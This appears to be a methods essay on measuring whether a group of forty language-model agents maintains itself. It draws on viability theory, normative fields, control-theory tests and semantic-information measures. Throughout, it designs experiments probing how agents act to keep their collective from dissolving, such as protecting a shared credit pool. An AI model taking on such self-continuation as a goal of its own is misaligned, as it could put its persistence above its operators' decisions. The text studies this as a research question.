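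A much simpler arrangement could look the same from outside. The company might keep a job queue from which any free agent takes the next job and completes it alone. Output would be steady, and the company could swap agents at any time. But the drawing would have forty arrows from the queue to the agents and no loop.

An experimenter who treats the queue as the collective will mistake its length for a sign of the collective's health, but the length only measures how much work the company has accepted. Barandiaran and colleagues quote Jonas's distinction between an artefact, which gets its identity from people, and a living thing, whose identity is "owned by, not loaned to" it. The forty agents at the queue are like the artefact in this respect, because they are a team only in the company's description.

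### Replacing the members

Once the experimenter has found a loop, they can test whether it depends on particular agents by replacing them one at a time. The experimenter removes one agent, adds a newcomer that runs on the same model, and waits for several jobs to go all the way round the loop. If the four processes still depend on one another, the experimenter replaces the next agent. After forty successful replacements, the organisation is still in place with none of its original members.

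The result depends heavily on what each newcomer brings. A copy of the old agent with all its private notes hardly counts as a replacement. If the newcomer's prompt tells it to act as a curator and lists a curator's duties, the role comes from the company, which could create it the same way with no other agents present. It is better to give newcomers only general instructions and let them learn their work from the other agents and the shared memory. Running the series of replacements with each kind of prompt would show how much of the organisation came from the prompts.

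Sometimes a replacement will fail. If the loop collapses whenever one particular curator leaves, the collective's survival depends on that curator staying. Barandiaran, Calleja-López and Cozzo similarly consider a core held together by a single leader much less collective than one with many paths between its members.

If the experimenter replaces all forty agents at once, it is harder to say whether the collective survives. The newcomers might read the memory and have the loop running again by evening. We could say either that the collective survived or that it dissolved and a new one formed from its files. I see nothing in the logs that would settle which description is right, so the experimenter has to choose one beforehand.

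### Stating dissolution as an event

The experimenter can now define dissolution without mentioning how many agents are running. Suppose that in trial runs a job takes about a day to go round the loop, and that breaks of up to thirty hours mend without outside help. The experimenter could reasonably define the collective as dissolved when, for seven days in a row, no closed loop of working links joins all four processes. A link might count as working if the receiving process uses at least a quarter of what the other produces. The seven-day period and the one-quarter threshold are both partly arbitrary, so the experimenter should check whether nearby values would change the conclusion.

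A collective can dissolve in this sense while all forty agents are still running, and it can survive after all forty have gone. To respond to danger, it has to respond to signs that appear before it dissolves. The experimenter therefore also needs variables that show how the organisation is doing before it fails, and there are five obvious candidates.

| Variable | Measure in the group of 40 | For | Against |
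|---|---|---|---|
| Working members | Agents that finished a task today | Easy to count, and at zero all work has stopped | Can stay at 40 after cooperation ends |
| Role coverage | Roles whose output other agents use | Follows the organisation through changes of member | Misses a decline in quality until a role fails |
| Shared memory | Share of consulted entries that are accurate | Decays without upkeep and carries knowledge to newcomers | Accuracy is costly to check |
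| Communication links | Removals needed to split the network | Can reveal a break-up while every agent still runs | Agents can talk without affecting one another's work |
| Resource inflow | Credit earned per day | Can fall well before the work stops | The group can live on savings, or dissolve with a full pool |

The number of working members is the worst guide to a collective's organisation, though it is the most tempting to use because it is already on the operator's dashboard. Communication links are a better guide, but how they are measured has to be chosen carefully. Barandiaran, Calleja-López and Cozzo define cohesion as the number of members whose removal would disconnect the core. However, the figures they give for the Spanish parties are for k-cores, sets in which every member has links to at least k others in the set. The Socialists scored 15. Two fully linked groups of sixteen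 that shared one member would also score 15, even though removing that member would disconnect them.

For the forty agents, the best variables to start with are role coverage, the accuracy of the memory, and credit. The first two describe the organisation itself, and every process consumes credit. The experimenter has to disturb the group to find out whether any of the three is essential in Ashby's sense.

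This work is wasted if an experimenter can move the boundary after seeing the result. Tomczyk reports an argument by Fred Cummins about the kitten whose mother keeps it warm. If an observer treats mother and kitten as one system, the source of the movement is inside the system, and the pair meets all three conditions for agency. In the same way, an experimenter could count a company's rescue of the credit pool as self-regulation by including the company in the collective. Or if the loop breaks and nine agents go on working together, an experimenter who hoped the collective would survive could say that those nine had been the collective all along.

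Such a claim can be honest, because groups can contain smaller groups. When Barandiaran, Calleja-López and Cozzo analysed tweets about a Catalan general strike in 2019, their method found two opposing communities at a coarse setting and split the Catalan side into three at a finer one. The experimenter should therefore fix the scale in advance, list the processes inside the boundary, and say whether a split into two complete loops would count as dissolution or reproduction. If a different boundary looks more promising afterwards, the experimenter should test it in a new run.

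## Mapping the limits of the collective's viability

A definition of dissolution specifies when the group of forty agents has ended, but the experimenter can't use it to determine whether the group could lose two of its four curators and recover, or whether it is already bound to fall apart although every agent is still busy. *Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026) distinguishes dying, a process that happens while the system is still within its limits, from death, the moment it crosses them. To test whether a collective responds to its own decline, the experimenter has to know which of its states lead to dissolution and how much would have to change in each to prevent it.

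### Two gaps in earlier models

Viability limits are usually drawn as a box, an idea that goes back to Ashby. One axis might be food and the other water, and the animal lives as long as its levels of both stay inside the box. Barandiaran and Egbert found two gaps in the models that use this picture.

One problem is that if crossing the edge of the box means death, the box leaves no room for reversible failure, which is much like the problem Di Paolo found in autopoiesis. If crossing the edge does not mean death, the box doesn't show how far out the animal can go and still come back.

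The other gap concerns how the viability limits arise. Some modellers set the limits by hand and studied how a system could stay within them. Others let the limits arise from a simulated metabolism but left out behaviour. Barandiaran and Egbert had combined behaviour with limits that arise from metabolism in earlier work, but those limits were rather trivial because the simulated cell died when it had no catalysts left or when its membrane burst. They argue that a real organism usually loses its viability well before it disintegrates, at the point where decay overtakes self-repair.

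Egbert and Barandiaran had already tried to measure these things in *Quantifying Normative Behaviour and Precariousness in Adaptive Agency* (2011). Their later model addresses both gaps with one equation.

### A cell that sets its own limit

The model is a very simple cell. $A$ is the concentration of chemicals that help to make more of themselves, and $F$ is the concentration of food. Two units of $A$ turn one unit of $F$ into a third unit of $A$. The reaction can also run backwards, and $A$ decays into waste. Together these give

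$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\frac{k_b A^3}{6} + \frac{k_f F A^2}{2} - k_d A$$

where the three terms are the backward reaction, growth and decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set $k_b = 0.45$ and $k_f = k_d = 1$.

Suppose $F$ stays at 1.4. If $A$ starts below 1.76, there is too little of it to replace what decays, and it falls to zero. If it starts above 1.76, it settles at 7.57, because the backward reaction grows with the cube of $A$ and stops it from rising further. The cell therefore has two stable states, dead at 0 and alive at 7.57, with a tipping point between them at 1.76.

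To find these values for any other food level, set the rate of change to zero and divide by $A$:

$$0.075A^2 - 0.5FA + 1 = 0$$

This has no solution when $F$ is below $\sqrt{1.2}$, or about 1.095. With less food than that, only $A = 0$ remains, so even a very well-fed cell will starve, though it will take longer.

The numbers 1.76 and 1.095 follow from the reaction rates, though Barandiaran and Egbert chose a reaction that they knew would have two stable states. The model therefore shows that a system's own processes can set a limit to its viability, but it gives no reason to expect such a limit in every system that maintains itself.

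### The regions and the normative field

Barandiaran and Egbert divide the states of a living system into regions. In the viable region, the system will stay alive if its conditions do not change. In the precarious region, it is still alive but will die unless they change. In the terminal region, it is also still alive, but no change in conditions can save it because of some limit in the system itself, such as how fast a cell's membrane can let in food.

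They then let the cell swim. In one version, it goes straight while food seems to be increasing and turns at random when food seems to be decreasing, though its readings contain some error. They show three cells that start at different distances from the richest spot. One starts in the precarious region, heads the wrong way for a while, reaches safety, strays out again and returns. The box could not represent such a history of mistakes and recoveries. Another cell first drifts away from the food, turns round too late, and dies while swimming back toward it.

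Barandiaran and Egbert divide the precarious region into an adaptive region, where the system's own behaviour can bring it back to safety, and a futile region, where nothing it can do in its actual environment will save it. A cell in the futile region might still recover if somebody added sugar to the dish, but a cell in the terminal region would not.

The normative field quantifies these regions by assigning to each precarious state the smallest change of conditions that would bring the system back to safety. Behaviour follows the norm when its effect correlates positively with this field, so the cell that turned round too late was following the norm even though it died. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, calls such an activity subfunctional, because it has the right direction but is too slow. An activity that does not correlate with the field at all is malfunctional.

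The normative field consists of facts about what would happen to the cell under other conditions, and nothing inside the cell represents it. Barandiaran and Egbert therefore call norms "virtual". Similarly, an experimenter will not find a collective's normative field in the agents' prompts or messages, even if the agents discuss their prospects.

### The same equation for a population of agents

We can reinterpret the equation to see what such a map would look like for a collective. The result is an illustration, not a published model, and its constants come from the cell rather than from measurements of agents.

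Let $A$ be the number of working agents in tens and $F$ the supply of compute, with time measured in weeks. An agent counts as working only if others use its output. It takes two working agents and a unit of compute to bring in a third, perhaps because one has to brief the newcomer while the other checks its first jobs. Agents also drop out of the shared work, after a week on average. When there are many agents, crowding also reduces their number, as they duplicate and undo one another's work.

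When $F$ is 1.4, the population settles at about 76 working agents and recovers from any loss that leaves at least 18. When $F$ is below 1.095, the population declines whatever its size.

Suppose the supply has fallen to 1.0, so that the population is precarious. The decline stops when growth balances the losses, and solving the equation for $F$ gives the supply at which this happens:

$$F = 0.15A + \frac{2}{A}$$

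This formula gives the supply needed for recovery as long as $A$ is no higher than 3.65, where the formula reaches its minimum of 1.095. A bigger population does not need to hold its present size. It can shrink safely to a lower stable level provided that $F$ is above 1.095, so 1.095 is the requirement for every $A$ above 3.65. (Strictly, the supply has to be a shade higher than these values, which only halt the decline.)

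| Working agents | Supply needed for recovery | One-off rise needed from 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.095 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.15 |

If nobody raises the supply, the population takes about 13 days to fall from 30 agents to 20 and about 11 more to fall to 10. It loses between five and six agents a week throughout, so the operator's dashboard would show a slow, fairly steady decline. Over the same period, the increase in supply needed to save the population grows almost tenfold.

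The table simplifies the normative field by having the supply jump once and then stay at the new level. Barandiaran and Egbert instead define the field by a sustained increase, at the lowest constant rate that would still save the system. Barandiaran defends this definition with the example of eating. Someone who has gone without food for a while does not have to eat everything at once, but has to start soon enough, and increase their intake fast enough, to avoid starving later.

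Raising the compute supply by 0.06 a week is slightly too slow to save the population of 30 agents, but 0.065 is enough. At that rate, the population stops shrinking after about a month, with 21 agents left and a supply of almost 1.3. A gradual correction can therefore save the population, but it ends up needing much more compute than a prompt one.

The other regions need further assumptions. Suppose that the agents share a slow connection to the model and cannot use more than 1.5 units of compute, even if given more. A population of fewer than 16 is then terminal. Suppose also that the agents can immediately raise their own supply to at most 1.2 units by taking on more paid work. They can then save themselves if at least 24 are still working. If at least 16 but fewer than 24 are working, they are in the futile region, where only the operator can rescue them. An experimenter who cut the population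 to 20 and saw it fail would learn nothing about its ability to respond to danger.

The tipping point depends on the assumption that it takes two agents to bring in a third. If one agent could do it alone, a single survivor with enough compute could rebuild the whole population, so no number of survivors would be too few. An experimenter should therefore test whether a real collective has a tipping point, rather than assume it does, by cutting some copies of the collective down to a few agents and seeing whether they regrow.

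The equation also treats the agents as interchangeable, although scouts, builders, checkers and curators have different roles. McShaffrey and Beer analysed two simulated cells that affect each other's chemistry. From some starting states, both survive indefinitely in a balance that depends on both of them. One cell cannot robustly survive alone, but the other can if the concentration of its key molecule is above 3.15 when its partner dies. A map of the forty-agent group would similarly have to show what happens after each kind of loss, because thirty agents without curators may be in more danger than twenty with all four roles filled.

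### Estimating the map for a real population

Nobody knows the equation for a real population of language-model agents, so the experimenter has to find the regions by running copies of the population until they dissolve. Each copy starts from a chosen state, such as two curators, a memory that is 70 per cent accurate and a given weekly supply of credit, and runs under constant outside conditions.

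During these runs the experimenter also has to close the channels through which the collective could correct itself. If the agents can raise their prices whenever credit runs short, a dangerous state that they recover from will look safe. But closing every channel at once may leave the collective with no safe state. Barandiaran sees no reason to expect that any living process is viable without regulation. He describes a version of the model cell that bursts if it has too much $A$. If that upper limit is low enough, the cell has no safe state and can survive only by alternating between eating too much and too little.

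He himself holds fixed only the parameter under study and leaves the rest of the system running, including its other regulation. For the forty agents, this would mean fixing prices in one set of runs and the number of jobs in another. Each set maps the limits for one channel, and the experimenter has to report which channels were open along with the limits.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so copies that start from the same state will not all meet the same fate. The experimenter can summarise them with a survival curve, which plots the share of copies that have not yet dissolved against time. If $n_i$ copies are still under observation and intact just before time $t_i$, and $d_i$ of them dissolve at that time, the standard estimate is

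$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

A copy that is still intact when the experiment stops is counted as surviving only until that date. A survival curve that falls for three weeks and then levels off at 40 per cent suggests that some copies escaped dissolution. If the curve falls slowly without levelling off, all the copies may eventually dissolve. Where the curves level off, the starting state from which half the copies recover is a reasonable estimate of the tipping point.

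The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced the viability kernel, the central concept in the general theory of such limits. The kernel is the set of states from which some course of action will keep a system within its limits indefinitely. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) explains that a system outside the kernel will leave its limits in finite time, whatever anyone does. Its example is a lake that receives run-off from farms. From a state outside the kernel, either the lake becomes choked with nutrients or the farms become unsustainable, even if both are healthy at the start.

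Suppose the operator of the illustrative population wants at least ten agents working and can set the supply anywhere up to 1.2. The kernel then starts at 24 agents. A population of 15 meets the requirement now but will certainly fall below ten later.

The kernel is based on the best possible course of action, which a real collective may be unable to find or take. It is therefore an upper bound on the set of states from which we could expect the collective to save itself. If a collective starts inside a kernel that the experimenter computed from the actions open to it, and still dissolves, it failed to take an available course of action that would have preserved it.

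Even a large number of runs can miss fatal regions. McShaffrey and Beer ran a simulated swimming cell from a million starting states and found one large safe region. They then calculated the boundaries directly, by finding the points where the cell's path just grazes a limit and tracing those paths backwards in time. This revealed two thin fatal regions next to the safe one that are hard to detect by sampling. Their method needs differential equations, which we don't have for a population of language models, and an experimenter who pays for every model call may only be able to afford a few hundred runs. A sensible approach would be to fit a rough equation to the early runs and start the remaining ones near the boundaries it predicts.

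### Slowing recovery as a warning sign

Running a collective until it dissolves takes a lot of resources, and is no use if the operator wants to keep the collective. A less demanding method is to disturb the collective slightly and time its recovery. Many systems recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point, an effect that physicists and ecologists call critical slowing down.

The illustrative population shows why. If it has settled at $A^*$, a small loss shrinks at the rate

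$$\lambda = A^*(0.15A^* - 0.5F)$$

With the supply at 1.4, the population recovers about two thirds of a small loss in two days. At 1.2 this takes five days, and at 1.1 it takes five weeks. At that supply level, the population settles at 40 agents and its tipping point has risen to 33, so losing eight agents would be fatal. The recovery rate $\lambda$ reaches zero at 1.095, where the stable level and the tipping point meet and disappear.

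Slower recovery can also be a false alarm. If the company moved all the agents to a model that took twice as long to do everything, recruitment, lapsing and crowding would all happen at half speed. The population would take twice as long to recover, but its stable size and tipping point would not change. Researchers also look for larger and longer-lasting fluctuations, which have the same cause as slow recovery, but a collective's output can also fluctuate more for a harmless reason, such as customers ordering more erratically.

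The warning sign can also miss a collapse. At a supply of 1.4, the population recovers from small losses within days and shows no warning sign. If an outage then stops 60 of its 76 agents at once, the remaining 16 are below the tipping point. The experimenter therefore has to check the sign against copies of the collective that dissolved, and trust it only for the kind of decline those copies went through.

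### Quotas, proxies and short runs

An operator's quota is easy to mistake for a viability limit. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) distinguishes limits that somebody imposes on a system from limits that arise from the system's own processes. Modellers nearly always impose the limits, for practical reasons, but Beer and colleagues wanted to show that a limit can be derived instead.

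Beer and colleagues studied the glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid in the Game of Life, a simulation in which each cell switches on or off according to the states of its neighbours. They broke the glider down into 352 processes with 5,912 dependencies between them, and worked out which surroundings it can survive. About 0.13 per cent of all the ways to fill the cells around a glider let it last to the next step. No one chose that limit, though they concede that it depends partly on the observer. They counted any disruption as the end of the glider, and the limit would move if they counted a glider that re-formed immediately as a survivor.

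Nobody could derive the limits of forty language-model agents in this way, but an experimenter can change the quota and observe the result. Suppose a script stops every agent when the shared balance falls to $50. If the experimenter lowers that threshold to $20 and the collective now keeps running until the balance reaches $20, the operator imposed the $50 limit. If the shared work fails whenever fewer than 16 agents are contributing, whatever the script's threshold, the limit comes from how the agents depend on one another.

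Another mistake is to map a convenient proxy instead of the variable that matters. *Methods for Measuring Viability and Evaluating Viability Indicators* (2018) proposes an information-theoretic way to judge how good such proxies are. One such measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about survival. Suppose 100 copies of the collective run and 50 dissolve. Of the 50 with the more accurate shared memories, 40 survive, compared with 10 of the others. Memory accuracy then provides about 0.28 of the one bit needed to tell whether a given copy will survive. If 26 of the 50 copies with the most messages survive, and 24 of the rest, message traffic provides only about 0.001 of a bit and is useless as an indicator.

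A proxy that did well in the test runs can still fail later. For example, credit may closely track the organisation's health while customers are the only source of money, but stop tracking it once the company begins to subsidise the pool.

A short run can make a collective look safer than it is, because a system that can last thirty days from a given state may not be able to last sixty. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) describes this using kernels computed up to a given time, the sets of states from which the system can last that long. These kernels can shrink but not grow as the time gets longer, and if they stop shrinking for good, what remains is the true kernel. The paper also remarks that when two populations are both growing at their minimum permitted levels, computing a kernel could seem pointless "since everything looks fine".

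A short run can be misleading, as the illustrative population shows. The population stays at 40 agents with a supply of 1.10. With a supply of 1.09, it loses only four agents in the first two months, which could be mistaken for chance, but is down to ten after about six months.

A stable state within the viability limits does not guarantee safety, because the system may cross a limit on the way to it. *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (2025) describes this for cells, and it could easily happen to a growing collective. Seventy-six agents might earn enough credit to cover what they use, but if newcomers use credit for two weeks before they earn any, the pool could run out before the collective reaches that size.

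The experiment itself can also move the limits. Barandiaran and Egbert left this out of their model, but they point out that animals exposed gradually to a poison can come to tolerate doses that would have killed them at the start. Agents that record each shortage in a shared memory may likewise cope better with the next one. The experimenter should therefore make the map with fresh copies of the collective. Before relying on the map for a collective that has been through a shortage, the experimenter should repeat a few of the runs with that collective.

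## Testing whether the collective senses and corrects its drift

An experimenter who has mapped the limits can push a copy of the collective towards one of them and compare what happens with what would have happened if the agents had not changed their behaviour.

### Disturbing one variable at a time

The American control theorist William Powers worked out the logic of this comparison and called it the test for the controlled variable. In his book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), he illustrated it with two rubber bands knotted together. Two people each hold one end, and one of them has privately decided to keep the knot over a mark on the table. Whenever the other person pulls, that person pulls back by the same amount. The knot hardly moves, even though each pull would normally move it. An observer who watched only their hands might miss this and conclude that one person was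 copying the other.

In Powers's test, a variable is probably under control if a disturbance moves it much less than expected. The tester then finds the action that opposes the disturbance and checks that control fails when the system can no longer act on the variable or perceive it.

Suppose the forty agents have $400 in their pool, and together they earn $40 an hour and spend the same amount. The experimenter diverts $10 an hour of their income for a day. If the agents changed nothing, the pool would fall by $240, to $160. If it falls by only $60, to $340, the agents have made up three quarters of the loss.

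According to the logs, the scouts stopped researching speculative jobs, which saved about $180. To check that this cut protected the pool, the experimenter repeats the drain with fresh copies whose scouts have to research the usual number of speculative jobs. If the balance now falls to about $160, the cut had corrected the drift. If it falls only to $320, because the checkers have started to economise instead, the evidence for control is stronger. The agents have then protected the balance in two different ways, which would be an odd coincidence if neither had anything to do with it.

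The predicted course should come from the mapping runs, in which the experimenter closed the channel under study, because a prediction from simple arithmetic can leave out recoveries that need no regulation. For example, the illustrative population regrows after a small loss even if its supply of compute never changes, just as a marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back by itself. The prediction has to include that regrowth, and only recovery beyond it counts as a correction.

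A thermostat would pass the test so far, because it opposes any departure from its setting, even when the danger is remote. Adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense only has to appear near the limit, so the agents may well let the pool drift while it is above some balance. To tell the two apart, the experimenter repeats the drain with $2,000, $1,000, $400 and $150 in the pool. The experimenter can also give some copies an extra $10 an hour. Agents that hold the pool at a target will spend the surplus, while agents that only keep the pool from running out can let the surplus accumulate.

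The same procedure works for the other variables. The experimenter could suspend two curators, or corrupt a tenth of the entries in the shared memory, and compare the decline with the decline in copies that cannot retrain a curator or check an entry.

### Scoring the response against the need

A response can oppose a disturbance and still be too small, or be the same size whatever the danger. The normative field gives a standard for the size of the response, which is the smallest change that would be enough. Barandiaran and Egbert describe behaviour as going against the norm when its effect correlates negatively with the field, and as neutral when there is no correlation, though they point out that neutrality is deadly for a system in the precarious region.

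In the illustrative population, the supply of compute had fallen to 1.0, and the extra supply needed for rescue rose as the number of working agents fell. Suppose the agents can buy more from a supplier, up to the 1.5 units their connection can carry. In one version, they always buy 0.2 extra units, and in another, they buy 0.01 extra units for every working agent short of 55.

| Working agents | Extra supply needed | Fixed purchase | Graded purchase |
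|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The fixed purchase rescues a population of 30 ($A = 3$ in the equation), which then grows to 56. At 20 ($A = 2$) it only slows the decline. The graded purchase works at all three sizes, and would work for a population as small as 19. If the agents keep adjusting it as they recover, they settle at 44 with a supply of 1.11. They therefore buy just over half as much extra compute as under the fixed rule.

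Across the three sizes, the graded purchase has a correlation of 0.91 with the need. The fixed purchase is always in the right direction, but its correlation with the need is undefined because it never varies. Even a high correlation doesn't show that the response is large enough. Purchases of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07 units would also have a correlation of 0.91, but all three populations would dissolve because each would get less than half of what it needed. The experimenter should therefore report both the correlation and the share of the need that the response met.

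The score has to be based on the compute the collective receives, because Barandiaran and Egbert define norm-following by the effect of behaviour. A request that the supplier refuses has no effect, however well it matches the need.

All three populations in the table started with the same supply, so agents that monitored only the supply would buy the same amount in each case, as the agents with the fixed rule do. Barandiaran and Egbert discuss this weakness in their own model cell, which moves towards food regardless of the state of its metabolism. They say that such a system can follow a norm "blindly", and they question whether it is really an agent. They propose making behaviour depend on $A$, either alone or together with $F$. The most informative test of a collective therefore compares copies that have the same surroundings but differ in their own condition.

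### The timing of an adaptive act

Di Paolo divides an adaptive act into an onset, an acceleration, a consummation and a cadence, or close. In the record of a draining credit pool, the onset might be the sixth hour, when spending first drops below its predicted level. The acceleration would be the next nine hours, when spending falls faster as more agents cut back. The consummation would come around the twentieth hour, when the balance stops falling, and the cadence would be the following two days, when the agents return to their usual spending.

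Other drops in spending follow a different pattern over time. If the agents stop only because the pool is empty and their calls to the model fail, spending drops abruptly, with no cut beforehand. If they cut their spending every Friday, the timing of the cut doesn't depend on the drain. The experimenter can check this by starting the drain at a random hour in each copy and seeing whether the start of the cut shifts with it.

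The shape is only supporting evidence, because an ordinary controller with a delay could also produce it. It is more useful for deciding how long to observe. Di Paolo argues that an adaptive act takes time, so examining a system over too short an interval won't reveal one. An experimenter who stopped after five hours would record no response, and one who read the balance once a week might find the pool healthy before and after the episode and miss it entirely. Observations should start before the disturbance and continue until well after the slowest recovery in the mapping runs, with frequent readings throughout.

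### Shuffling what the agents know

Blocking the scouts' cut shows how the agents protected their pool. To show that they protected it because it was running low, the experimenter has to interfere with what they know about its balance.

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) develops a general method for this. It starts with what it calls syntactic information, the statistical dependence between a system and its environment, whether or not it matters to the system. Semantic information is the part the system needs to keep existing.

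Their examples show how to find that part by moving a system to new surroundings, which destroys the correlations between the two. Rocks swapped between fields last as long as before, and hurricanes moved to another stretch of warm ocean keep going, because neither needs those correlations. But a bird moved to a different forest after hiding its food is more likely to die, because it needs memories that match its surroundings.

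Let $X$ be the state of the system and $Y$ the state of the environment. At the start they have some joint distribution $p(x_0, y_0)$. Scrambling replaces it with $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$. Each state of the system is as common as before, and so is each state of the environment, but neither is now any guide to the other. Kolchinsky and Wolpert let both versions run until a time $\tau$ and compare them with a viability function $V$, which measures the system's degree of existence:

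$$\Delta V = V(p_{X_\tau}) - V(\hat p_{X_\tau})$$

Here $\hat p$ is the distribution that results from the scrambling, and $\Delta V$ is the viability value of the information. This value can be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it.

This version measures stored information, like the bird's memories. Agents that read a balance every hour acquire new information, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call "observed". To measure it, Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave the starting state unchanged and scramble the flow of information from environment to system at every step. The size of that flow is the transfer entropy, $I(Y_t; X_{t+1} \mid X_t)$, which is how much the environment's present state adds to a prediction of the system's next state when we already know the system's present state.

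Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy for $V$, so $V$ is high when the system's possible states fall within a narrow range. That makes sense for an organism, which decays into disorder when it dies, but not for software, because forty idle agents are very orderly. They acknowledge that the scientist chooses the function, and they allow other choices, including the probability that the system is in a viable state. A better choice for a collective would be the probability that it has not dissolved by a certain day.

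Suppose the experimenter starts 200 copies of the collective with draining pools, and the agents in each copy get an hourly report of the balance. In 100 copies the reports are accurate. In the rest, the reports come from another copy's pool. On day 60, 80 of the first hundred are intact, and 45 of the second. The value of the information is then

$$\Delta V = 0.80 - 0.45 = 0.35$$

with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.48.

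This design works only if the copies have different starting balances and rates of loss. Otherwise, the agents could still estimate their own balance well from another copy's. Each copy should get its reports from the same source throughout, so that the figures change smoothly and the agents do not learn to ignore them.

Part of the loss may come from agents being misled by false reports rather than simply not knowing the pool's balance. An agent that reads $20 when the pool holds $900 may close down profitable work. A third group of copies, with no reports at all, would help separate the two effects. If 78 out of 100 copies in this group survived, the collective hardly needed the reports, and the false figures caused most of the loss.

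Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble information partially, by merging states of the environment so that the system cannot distinguish them. The amount of semantic information is the least information the system can keep without losing any viability. In their simulation, an agent in the middle of a row of five places has $\log_2 5$, or 2.32, bits of information about which one holds food. It can eat from any of the three middle places without moving, so it does not need to distinguish between them. Only 1.37 of its 2.32 bits contribute to its survival.

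The experimenter could tell the forty agents only whether the pool is above or below $500, instead of giving them the exact balance. If survival stays at 80 per cent, the agents need no finer information. If survival falls, they were probably using the size of the shortage, as a graded response requires.

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the method to a simulated forager that burns fuel as it moves and turns towards any food it detects. They added random errors to its direction and measured its average lifetime over 10,000 runs at each of 200 levels of error. Its lifetime hardly changed until the errors passed a threshold, then fell steeply. The threshold depends on how far the forager can reach compared with how far it can sense. If it can reach half as far as it can sense, it tolerates errors of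 up to 30 degrees either way and needs only about 2.6 bits of information about the food's direction.

Slightly inaccurate reports might therefore do a collective no harm even if it could not survive without reports. If adding a small error to the reported balance has no effect, the experimenter has to increase the error until the reports are useless, and can conclude that the agents do not need them only if there is still no effect.

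*Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024) studies something closer to a collective. Black and white daisies cover a simulated planet, and because black ones absorb more sunlight and white ones reflect more, changes in their numbers keep the temperature in a range where they can grow. The paper treats all the daisies together as the agent and measures its viability by the share of habitable land they cover. It finds that the daisies and the planet become more closely correlated as the star grows brighter. But it does not scramble these correlations, because that takes too much computation for all but the smallest systems, so it does not show that the daisies need them.

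In any case, scrambling might not show whether daisies are monitoring anything. The planet could become uninhabitable if they stopped responding to temperature, but no daisy monitors the climate, since each kind just grows faster at some temperatures than at others. Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately don't distinguish sensors from other parts, so their method can show that a dependence matters to a system without showing that the system monitors anything. With AI agents, the experimenter can avoid this problem by shuffling the reports and leaving the money alone. An agent whose calls fail for lack of credit will stop spending whatever the reports contain, so any difference between the groups comes from what the agents read.

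*The Physics of Life*, a 2025 review, also covers an application to networks of coupled oscillators. Like the daisies, the oscillators exchange no messages. Forty language-model agents are easier to experiment on because an experimenter can shuffle their messages, though each run costs far more.

### Whether the collective or its members regulate

Forty agents could save the pool by each reading its balance and deciding to use less. The members may then be protecting the collective without the collective regulating itself.

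The experimenter can investigate this by running each of the forty agents alone. Each agent gets accurate reports of a draining pool, but its messages are recordings from a healthy run, because a builder that received no briefs would stop working whether or not the pool was draining. The experimenter then adds up the agents' spending cuts. In the earlier example, the whole group saved $180 in a day, or $7.50 an hour. If the separate cuts also total $7.50 an hour, the group's response is no more than the sum of what its members would do alone. If they total $2, or $30 because every agent stops all its work, the group's response depends on how the agents adjust to one another.

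A second experiment keeps the group together but replaces the agents' messages and shared files with those from another copy of the group, so the agents read the same amount. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a guessing game to study this kind of coordination. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents do not know the size of the group or what the others have guessed, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. This makes it easy to overcorrect. If the total is 60 and the target is 50, and every agent lowers its guess by two, the next total will be 40.

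Riedl tested the groups for synergy, which is information that the agents carry jointly but none carries alone. For example, when two coins are tossed, neither coin alone shows whether they match, but both together do. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) summarises the results. Groups without special instructions had strong synergy over time but little coordinated alignment. Telling agents to think about the other agents made the groups' behaviour more stable. Performance improved only in groups that combined integration with differentiation, where the agents worked towards the same total but did not all do the same thing.

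Synergy is not enough to show that a group corrects itself, because Riedl's groups could have high synergy and still coordinate poorly. The experimenter also set the target, which had nothing to do with any limit to the group's viability. The measure would be more useful combined with a drain on the group's pool. Suppose synergy rose as the pool ran down, but rose less in copies of the group that had their messages shuffled and also failed to save their pools. That would be evidence that the correction depended on the agents' joint activity.

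The last experiment replaces the best-informed agent, which the experimenter can identify by shuffling the reports to one agent at a time and seeing whose errors cost the pool most. The newcomer does not get the old agent's private notes. In other copies, the experimenter replaces an agent chosen at random, to allow for the disruption that any replacement causes. The three experiments together can distinguish between three arrangements:

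| Experiment | Agents respond separately | One agent directs the rest | Agents adjust to one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run each agent alone and add up the cuts | Same total as the group | Much smaller total | Different total |
| Shuffle messages and shared files | Little change | Correction fails | Correction weakens or fails |
| Replace the best-informed agent | Little change | Correction fails until a successor takes over | Little change |

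A collective may still regulate itself when one agent directs the rest. We say that the body regulates blood sugar, even though the pancreas does it, because the body maintains the pancreas. When a newcomer replaces the directing agent, the role belongs to the organisation if the other agents brief the newcomer or one of them starts watching the balance. If the pool runs out while they wait for instructions, the collective depended on a regulator that it could not replace.

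Separate responses are harder to classify. Honeybees also respond individually, but each depends on the colony for its ability to respond at all. An AI agent that would economise in the same way with any colleagues, or with none, does not depend on the collective for its response. The regulation in that case belongs to the members. (Whether they are following a rule that an operator wrote is a further question.)

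### Avoiding false results

A collective that withstands the drain may be merely robust. The copies with closed channels test for this, since a merely robust collective will do just as well with its channels closed. Some copies should also go through a sham disturbance, in which the experimenter interrupts the agents in the same way but takes no money, in case the interruption itself makes them cautious.

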